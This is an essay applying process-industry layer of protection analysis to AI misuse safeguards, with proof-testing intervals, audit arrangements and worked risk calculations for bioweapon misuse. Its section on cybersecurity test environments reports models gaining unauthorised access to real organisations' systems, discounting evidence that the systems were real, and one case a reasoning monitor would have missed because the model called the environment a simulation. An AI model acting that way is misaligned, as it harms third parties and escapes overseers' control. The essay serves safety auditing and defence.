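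Layer of protection analysis requires a plant to keep data that support each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the plant must be audited to check that it collects them. For a layer that depends on a person, the data come from drills. A PFD of 0.1 requires a fast and correct response in nine drills out of ten, and a PFD of 0.01 requires one in 99 out of 100. The first audit typically comes after a year and later ones every five years. That interval is far too long for an AI safeguard, since Claude Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 within three months.

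### Changes that leave no visible fault

HSE's four audit questions are how a layer can degrade, what to check, how often to check it, and how to confirm that people do the checks rigorously. HSE stresses that an audit of the management system alone can't answer them. The site also needs functional tests and must keep the records for later examination.

For an AI safeguard, the first two questions have at least these answers:

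| Change | How protection can fall | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Refusals weaken, or a probe reads activity it was not trained on | Whole test campaigns against the new version |
| Moved threshold or rewritten policy | The classifier misses more as false alarms fall | The miss rate and the false-alarm rate together |
| Customer exemption | Blocking stops for an account, and perhaps logging too | A request that should be blocked, sent from that account |
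| New tool | Harmful output leaves by a route that the classifier doesn't read | The same test requests, sent through the tool |
| Newly circulated jailbreak | Nothing changes at the developer, but more people can get through | The jailbreak itself, replayed against every model in service |

A developer's engineers would notice a new model version but might miss exemptions building up, because each approval is an ordinary business decision. HSE warns of a similar problem with tanks, where an analyst may assume a certain number of fillings a year and trade may then increase without anyone treating this as a change to the safety analysis.

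Anthropic's August revision of Fable 5's biology classifier was at least deliberate, and the company consulted internal and outside experts about it. The revision would have been a good example of change control, a plant's procedure for reviewing a modification before it goes into service, if Anthropic had published the classifier's miss rates from before and after.

### A different version from the one requested

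Even a careful tester may not know which model gave an answer. In the study of AI judges that approve or block an agent's actions, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in each reply that recorded the model actually used. Yang had saved this field for the new data, but the archived results from earlier judges lack it, so nobody can check them for the same fault.

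The substitutions were concentrated in one of the three sets of test cases, so comparing subjects would partly have meant comparing models. Yang had to abandon an analysis rule declared in advance, but a repeat with fixed model versions gave the same overall pattern.

This was a research test and not a safeguard in service. But a company that builds a product on a hosted model could face the same problem. Suppose that the new version misses 1 per cent of harmful requests and the old one 5 per cent. If the old version answers 50 batches in every 112, the average miss rate is

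(62 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.05) / 112 = 0.028,

and the credit per request is 36 instead of 100. Recording the served version with every test and every blocked request would cost little and would reveal the substitution.

### Eleven months without a filter

A setting can also remove a layer. Anthropic introduced its blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached any review.

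On that route the classifiers had a PFD of 1, and monitoring failed for the same reason. The remaining check was the vendors who hired the contractors, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even a less capable attacker.

Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent in the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from other use. Staff read all 62 of the last group and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the consequences, though it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. It doesn't restore any credit to the layer, just as a year without incidents doesn't show that a disconnected trip works.

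Like the missing padlock at Buncefield, this fault meant that the layer had apparently never worked on this route. A tester with a contractor's account could have found it on the first day by sending one request that the classifier should block. The company said the discovery made it more likely that it has similar faults it doesn't know about. It also raised its February assessment of its models' risk from "very low" to "low", because that assessment had not considered the contractor platforms.

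### Test environments left open

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The incidents show how a configuration error can defeat a boundary that everyone assumes is there, though they were not misuse, because no one was trying to cause harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests ran in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. These should have had no internet connection, and the prompts told the models that they had none, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company noticed. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's disclosure of a similar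 incident prompted Anthropic to begin its review on 23 July, and it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic said it would have helped to test every path to the internet beforehand, watch the logs during the runs, and read more of the transcripts afterwards. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

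The prompt's statement that there was no internet access could not count as another layer, because it did not block the connection. It may have made the models less cautious by giving them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Anthropic (2026) later largely withdrew that reading, reporting that the models had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A truthful prompt alone might therefore not have prevented the harm, though Anthropic still believes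 that proper isolation would have.

The audit's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for outside investigators, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reading the 9.2 million flagged in the first, and found nothing else as serious.

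Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, is not independent of the model because it takes the model's account as evidence. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the environment as a simulation.

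The company has since added several layers and a routine for checking them:

- A classifier watches each internal cyber test, blocks attempts to escape or to use an unexpected connection, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Anthropic has asked outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- Those testers should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved within its limits.
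- They should also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout each run.

The clearest case of change control came earlier, in Anthropic's reinforcement learning exercises. By spring the company was producing exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged over 10 per cent of the exercises as faulty, and required each repaired exercise to be certified again before use. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A developer could apply the same freeze and certification to classifiers and exemptions.

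### What a proof test would consist of

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps for developers: stating what the safeguards must achieve, describing the safeguards, gathering evidence, planning how to reassess them after release, and justifying why all this is enough. Proof tests belong in the reassessment plan, which should include more than one kind because different tests find different faults.

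An automated check can test every route, including exempted accounts and contractor platforms, with a request that should be blocked. It finds any layer that somebody has switched off, and it can run daily. A fixed regression set of harmful requests and old jailbreaks shows whether a new version or threshold performs worse than the last. Because the set is fixed, it can't reveal new kinds of attack, so finding those takes continuous red-teaming and bounties.

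Anthropic plans to develop its internal red-teaming until it finds potential jailbreaks better than all its bounty programme participants combined, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The target is useful because the company could measure it by comparing what each group finds in the same period, though the comparison would not show how many jailbreaks both groups had missed.

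The interval between tests limits the credit, by the same formula as for a trip. Suppose that one silent fault a year disables a layer. With a test every T years, the layer is out of action for a fraction T/2 of the time:

| Interval between tests | PFD from undetected faults | Highest possible credit |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | about 0.25 | 4 |
| Three months | about 0.125 | 8 |
| One week | about 0.01 | 100 |

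A layer would need a test at least every ten weeks to earn a credit of 10, even if it stopped every attack while it was working. Repair time and attackers who wait for a fault both add to the PFD. Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a system card with each new model. The August report has a section on the availability and repair of universal jailbreaks. If the layer were tested only for those reports, it would qualify for a credit of 4 to 8 in the table. Anthropic tests more often than it reports, but outsiders can't credit tests whose dates and results they don't have.

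Testing at calendar intervals is not enough either, because a new version can invalidate an earlier result. But a full test after every change would take a lot of time. By the 95 per cent bound used earlier, supporting a campaign credit of 10 takes 29 campaigns without a success. At 40 hours each, that is 1,160 hours, or nearly 14,000 hours a year for a developer that changes something every month. A workable approach would be to reserve full campaigns for new model versions and rewritten policies, and use the regression set for smaller changes. Developers would then need a written rule on which changes count as small, applied by someone outside the product team.

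### Who can audit, and what they can reach

An outsider can audit a developer's documents or the performance of its safeguards, and most existing arrangements start with documents. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It published one assessment of the original text and another that anticipated revisions. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but even if METR had reviewed the section on biological weapons, it could hardly have exposed the risk from the contractor platforms, because the report did not mention that risk.

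| Arrangement | Force | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documents first, then tests of the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Documents, and some outside evaluation |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | Performance only if auditors may attack the running system |
| California's auditor registry | State register | Who the auditors are |
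| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Performance, if the access is wide enough |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Mainly internal controls |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can fine developers of general-purpose models and demand documents from them. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model through the API or source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. An evaluator with that access could measure a refusal rate, but would also need accounts like those of ordinary and exempted customers to measure the whole set of layers.

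The 2025 Code of Practice commits developers who sign its safety chapter to assess and report serious risks and, with exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators. This can produce evidence about performance, but the developer still chooses much of what to test.

The American state measures raise the question of what auditors do once they are admitted. A register of qualified auditors doesn't produce test results. An audit under a law such as SB 315 could stop at checking whether a developer followed its own published framework, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic has had since December 2025. HSE would call this an audit of the management system, which is necessary but doesn't yield a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

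Embedded evaluators work inside a company and could check whether a flag has switched off a classifier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The value of these pledges depends on whether evaluators can choose their own tests and publish the failures. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and a company could satisfy it without anyone testing a safeguard by attacking it.

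METR's investigation of the four test incidents goes further than a document review. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. The investigation concerns how the models behaved in tests, so it won't produce a failure rate for the misuse safeguards.

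US congressman Greg Casar's office wrote to Anthropic again in September to ask whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, a question Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed. An auditor with access to the network logs could answer it without relying on the recollections of staff at either company.

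## A worked credit calculation for a hosted model

A LOPA produces a worksheet, usually one page for each scenario. Parvati Consulting's *LOPA Worksheet*, a blank form for engineers, has lines for the consequence, the initiating event, any conditional modifiers and the independent protection layers, with a separate box for safeguards that get no credit. At the bottom, the analyst enters the calculated frequency, the frequency the organisation will tolerate, and the actions needed to close any gap. Bridges and colleagues think nobody needs special software for this arithmetic, which only involves adding the exponents of powers of ten, as in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

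### One scenario, three answers

Take a persistent individual who works alone for months and uses an ordinary account on a hosted model to get help with a biological attack. The consequence is an attack that kills between 11 and 50 people. Suppose that ten people a year, worldwide, start such a campaign.

The figure of ten is invented, and public evidence shows only that the true number isn't zero. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes several cases, from the company's latest threat report, of scientific researchers using its models for that purpose. WDBO reports more cautiously that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to such weapons. Several cases at one developer would be consistent with ten worldwide or with a hundred, since Anthropic can count only the people it noticed. Trained researchers may also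 have more skill than the person in this scenario.

Developers publish lists of safeguards, which makes it tempting to multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The worksheet below gives each of five listed layers a PFD of 0.1, then repeats the calculation under stricter conditions.

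| Line of the worksheet | Safeguards list | LOPA rules applied | Evidence applied too | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 10 | 10 | 10 | Illustrative |
| Account access | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 illustrative; 1 follows from the rules |
| Input classifier, refusal training, output classifier | 0.1 each | 0.1 for all three together | 0.5 for all three together | 0.1 illustrative; 0.5 sourced, from Anthropic's paid red-teaming |
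| Obstacle outside the AI system | 0.1 | 0.1, if somebody audits it | 1 | 0.1 illustrative; 1 because nobody yet audits it |
| Safeguards without credit | None | Monitoring, bans, usage policy | Monitoring, bans, usage policy | Follows from the rules |
| Attacks a year | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 5 | Calculated |

The list gives 10 × 0.1⁵ = 0.0001 attacks a year, or one every 10,000 years. Applying the rules with the same invented PFDs gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years, which is 1,000 times as often. A factor of 100 comes from counting refusal and the two classifiers as one layer because they process the same text. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) shows that even a small common cause can dominate the combined failure probability when the separate failures are rare. The other factor of 10 comes from giving account access no credit, because anyone can open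 an ordinary account.

The outside obstacle can be assigned a PFD of 0.1 only if somebody audits it. Without an audit, the calculation gives one attack a year. Screening of DNA orders is the best candidate for this obstacle, but it could qualify for a PFD of 0.1 only if every supplier had to screen.

The last calculation uses the credits that the evidence supports at the end of 2026. Testing supports a credit of 2 for refusal and classifiers together against someone who spends 400 hours looking for a jailbreak, and the outside obstacle gets a credit of 1. The result is 10 × 0.5 = 5 attacks a year. A developer with records of prompt bans could claim another credit of 2 for monitoring, which would lower the result to 2.5.

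The true rate can't be five attacks a year. If it were, the chance of a year without one would be e⁻⁵, less than 1 per cent, and such attacks have been far rarer than five a year. Either far fewer than ten people try, or obstacles outside the AI system stop nearly all of them. The 5 means only that the developer can demonstrate a halving of the risk. Bridges and colleagues report that the process industry tends to overestimate risk and pay for safety systems it doesn't need. An AI developer that overestimated risk in the same way might block a great deal of honest work.

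### Other actors and the open-weight route

The other scenarios use the same calculation with different numbers of campaigns, all invented. The hosted rows use the same five layers. The open-weight model has only refusal training and the outside obstacle.

| Scenario | Campaigns a year | Safeguards list | LOPA rules applied | Evidence applied too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user, hosted model | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
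| Persistent individual, hosted model | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Organised group, hosted model | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Persistent individual, open-weight model | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The casual user's row is absurd as a forecast. The evidence supports a credit of 10 for refusal training with a well-tested system prompt, or 100 if the developer has also measured what its classifiers add on that subject. Dividing 1,000 campaigns by either figure still leaves far more than the historical record shows. The row pairs the wrong cause and consequence, because someone who gives up after a few refusals will hardly ever carry out months of laboratory work. An analyst would do better to pair casual users with smaller harms that take less persistence.

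The list overstates protection against the organised group by a factor of 100,000, because the evidence supports none of its five credits. It overstates protection against the casual user by a factor of 10,000, so the error is largest for the people most able to cause harm.

Refusal training gets no credit in the open-weight row. The error is smaller there (a factor of 100) only because the row lists fewer safeguards. A developer that releases both hosted and open-weight models needs both rows.

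### Changing the two least certain inputs

HSE expects a LOPA to include a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when the assumptions change. For the persistent individual, the weakest inputs are the number of campaigns, which nobody measures, and the PFD of the merged layer, which can rise to nearly 1 while a universal jailbreak circulates. The table varies both and keeps the outside obstacle at 0.1, a generous value.

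| Campaigns a year | Merged layer at 0.01 | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The twelve results differ by a factor of 10,000, so the table can't show how often attacks will happen. But all of them are higher than the 0.0001 that the list produced. The lowest is ten times higher, and it assumes a PFD of 0.01 for the merged layer. To claim that PFD, a developer would need about 300 clean test campaigns, or 120,000 hours at 400 hours each.

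The two inputs can also change together, for instance when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Going from ten campaigns at 0.1 to 100 campaigns at 1 raises the result a hundredfold, from 0.1 a year to 10. An analyst who varied one input at a time would see only a tenfold change.

### The missing target

The worksheet's line for a tolerable frequency is still blank. Other industries have figures for this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which argues for such limits in AI, cites those for aviation and nuclear power. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) derives targets for single LOPA scenarios at chemical plants from HSE's guidance. The Process Improvement Institute, the consulting firm where Bridges and Dowell work, uses looser targets.

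| Source | What the figure limits | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | Failures that prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear industry | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| HSE | An accident that kills 50 or more, from one industrial activity | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
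| Stanley and colleagues | One scenario that kills ten | 1 in 100,000 a year at an existing site; 1 in a million at a new one |
| Process Improvement Institute | One scenario; a whole site | 1 in 1,000 a year; 1 in 100 a year |

HSE's figure fits the upper end of the scenario in the worksheet. The frequency from the list, one attack in 10,000 years, would meet that figure. The frequency under the LOPA rules is 500 times too high, and even the best result in the sensitivity table is five times too high.

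The units matter as much as the figures. A limit of one in a billion works for aviation because it applies to an hour of flight. With the same limit per request, a hosted model that answered a billion requests a day could cause one catastrophe a day and still comply. A yearly limit avoids this, but somebody then has to divide it among the causes. Stanley and colleagues set the target for each scenario ten times lower than the limit for the site, on the rough assumption that a site has ten such scenarios. HSE lists mistakes in dividing a target between tanks among the common failings of early LOPAs.

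HSE's guidance on larger accidents lowers the limit in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that would kill 1,000 people is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year. Extending the line to a million deaths gives a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, but the published curve stops at 1,000. Stanley and colleagues don't consider LOPA the best tool for events that would kill more than ten people, and prefer fuller quantitative methods for them.

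No comparable figure for AI catastrophes has gained acceptance. One objection to proposing one is that nobody has the authority to set it. HSE regulates workplaces in one country, and its criterion covers a single industrial activity. A hosted model has users in many countries, and the victims of an attack may live in a country with no say over the developer.

The British experience weakens this objection. Stanley and colleagues note that the criteria for chemical sites are not law. The standard for trips lets each company set its own target, and regulators usually ask the company to show that its target is at least as strict as HSE's. A government could publish a default figure for AI on the same terms. Without one, developers' targets would probably diverge. Stanley and colleagues found that targets for similar plants with similar hazards did, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Commercial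 pressure would also affect the choice of target. When Britain consulted on limits for accidents with many victims, the chemical industry warned that strict limits could put it at a disadvantage in the world market.

### What developers claim

AI developers mostly use a different kind of limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A threshold describes what a model can do, but not how many people will try to misuse it or what else might stop them. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because they aren't tied to a particular accident.

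For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, scored OpenAI's framework at 0 per cent on whether it expresses tolerable risk as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. The framework defines its highest level as a "meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector" and gives no probability.

Anthropic also gives its verdicts in words. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that catastrophic risks from releasing the model "remain low given our current mitigations". A developer could call the risk low whether it had calculated 0.0001 attacks a year or 0.1. In July, the company's card for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on comparison, noting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated very low. That rating covers risk from the model's own behaviour,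 not from misuse.

One of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports lists seven safeguards against chemical and biological misuse:

- real-time classifiers
- offline monitoring
- access controls
- a bug bounty programme
- threat intelligence
- rapid response
- security for the model's weights

If each of the listed safeguards had a PFD of 0.1, their combined credit would be ten million. Under the LOPA rules, the bounty programme and rapid response maintain the classifiers and are not layers themselves. Threat intelligence counts as part of monitoring, and weight security protects against theft, which is a different scenario. This leaves only classifiers and monitoring for the route through an ordinary account, with a combined credit of at most 4 against a persistent individual.

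Anthropic has published reduction factors for its classifiers, but they apply to single attempts, not campaigns. No developer appears to have published a number for how much its safeguards together reduce the frequency of a harm.

Outside reviewers can still challenge a verdict in words. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was "very low", and found significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument. thezvi notes that the trust with the power to request an outside review of the August report had not done so.

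The August report also gives absolute risk and marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies choose different baselines for marginal risk, including competitors' models and their own previous ones. If every developer measures against a rising baseline, total risk can grow while each release looks acceptable.

### Invented numbers that look precise

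A reader who sees "0.1 attacks a year" in a table may take it for an estimate, although it was calculated from an invented starting figure of ten. HSE declined to suggest values for conditional modifiers in its own guidance because analysts often copy published figures and ignore the caveats beside them. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes LOPA as only semi-quantitative, even for plants with real failure data.

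Experience in those plants supports the objection. The Process Improvement Institute reports that sites holding each scenario to 1 in 1,000 a year have about one accident in 100 years, even with 1,000 scenarios. Adding up the limits would give one accident a year. Many scenarios are presumably well below their limits, but the sum is still a poor forecast. Bridges and colleagues' comparison with nuclear meltdowns is wrong by a similar amount in the other direction. An AI worksheet has much weaker data than either.

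However, some of the calculation's conclusions hardly depend on the data. The 0.1 would fall to the list's 0.0001 only if the number of campaigns, the merged layer's PFD and the outside obstacle's PFD were all ten times lower. If the merging rule is too strict, and refusal and the classifiers deserve separate credits of 10, the result is 0.01, still 100 times the list's figure. Account access gets no credit however many people try. The order of the actors doesn't depend on the number of attempts either, because the credit for refusal and classifiers is 10 against a casual user, 2 against a persistent individual and 1 against an organised group.

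Which route causes more attacks depends on how many campaigns use each. With ten campaigns on each route, the open-weight model leads to 10 attacks a year and the hosted model to 5, but 30 campaigns on the hosted model would lead to 15. An analyst therefore needs the number of campaigns on each route, as well as these tables, to decide which route deserves more attention.

The Process Improvement Institute goes further and plays down the frequencies. It says that in what it describes as millions of scenario-years, it has never seen an accident in which two properly designed and maintained protection layers were in place. It advises concentrating on whether each layer meets the definition. This is a consulting firm's recollection, and it comes from plants where nobody was trying to defeat the layers. But a developer could apply the advice to the worksheet without inventing figures, by leaving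 the line for campaigns blank, recording who tests each layer and how often, and crossing out every layer that nobody tests.
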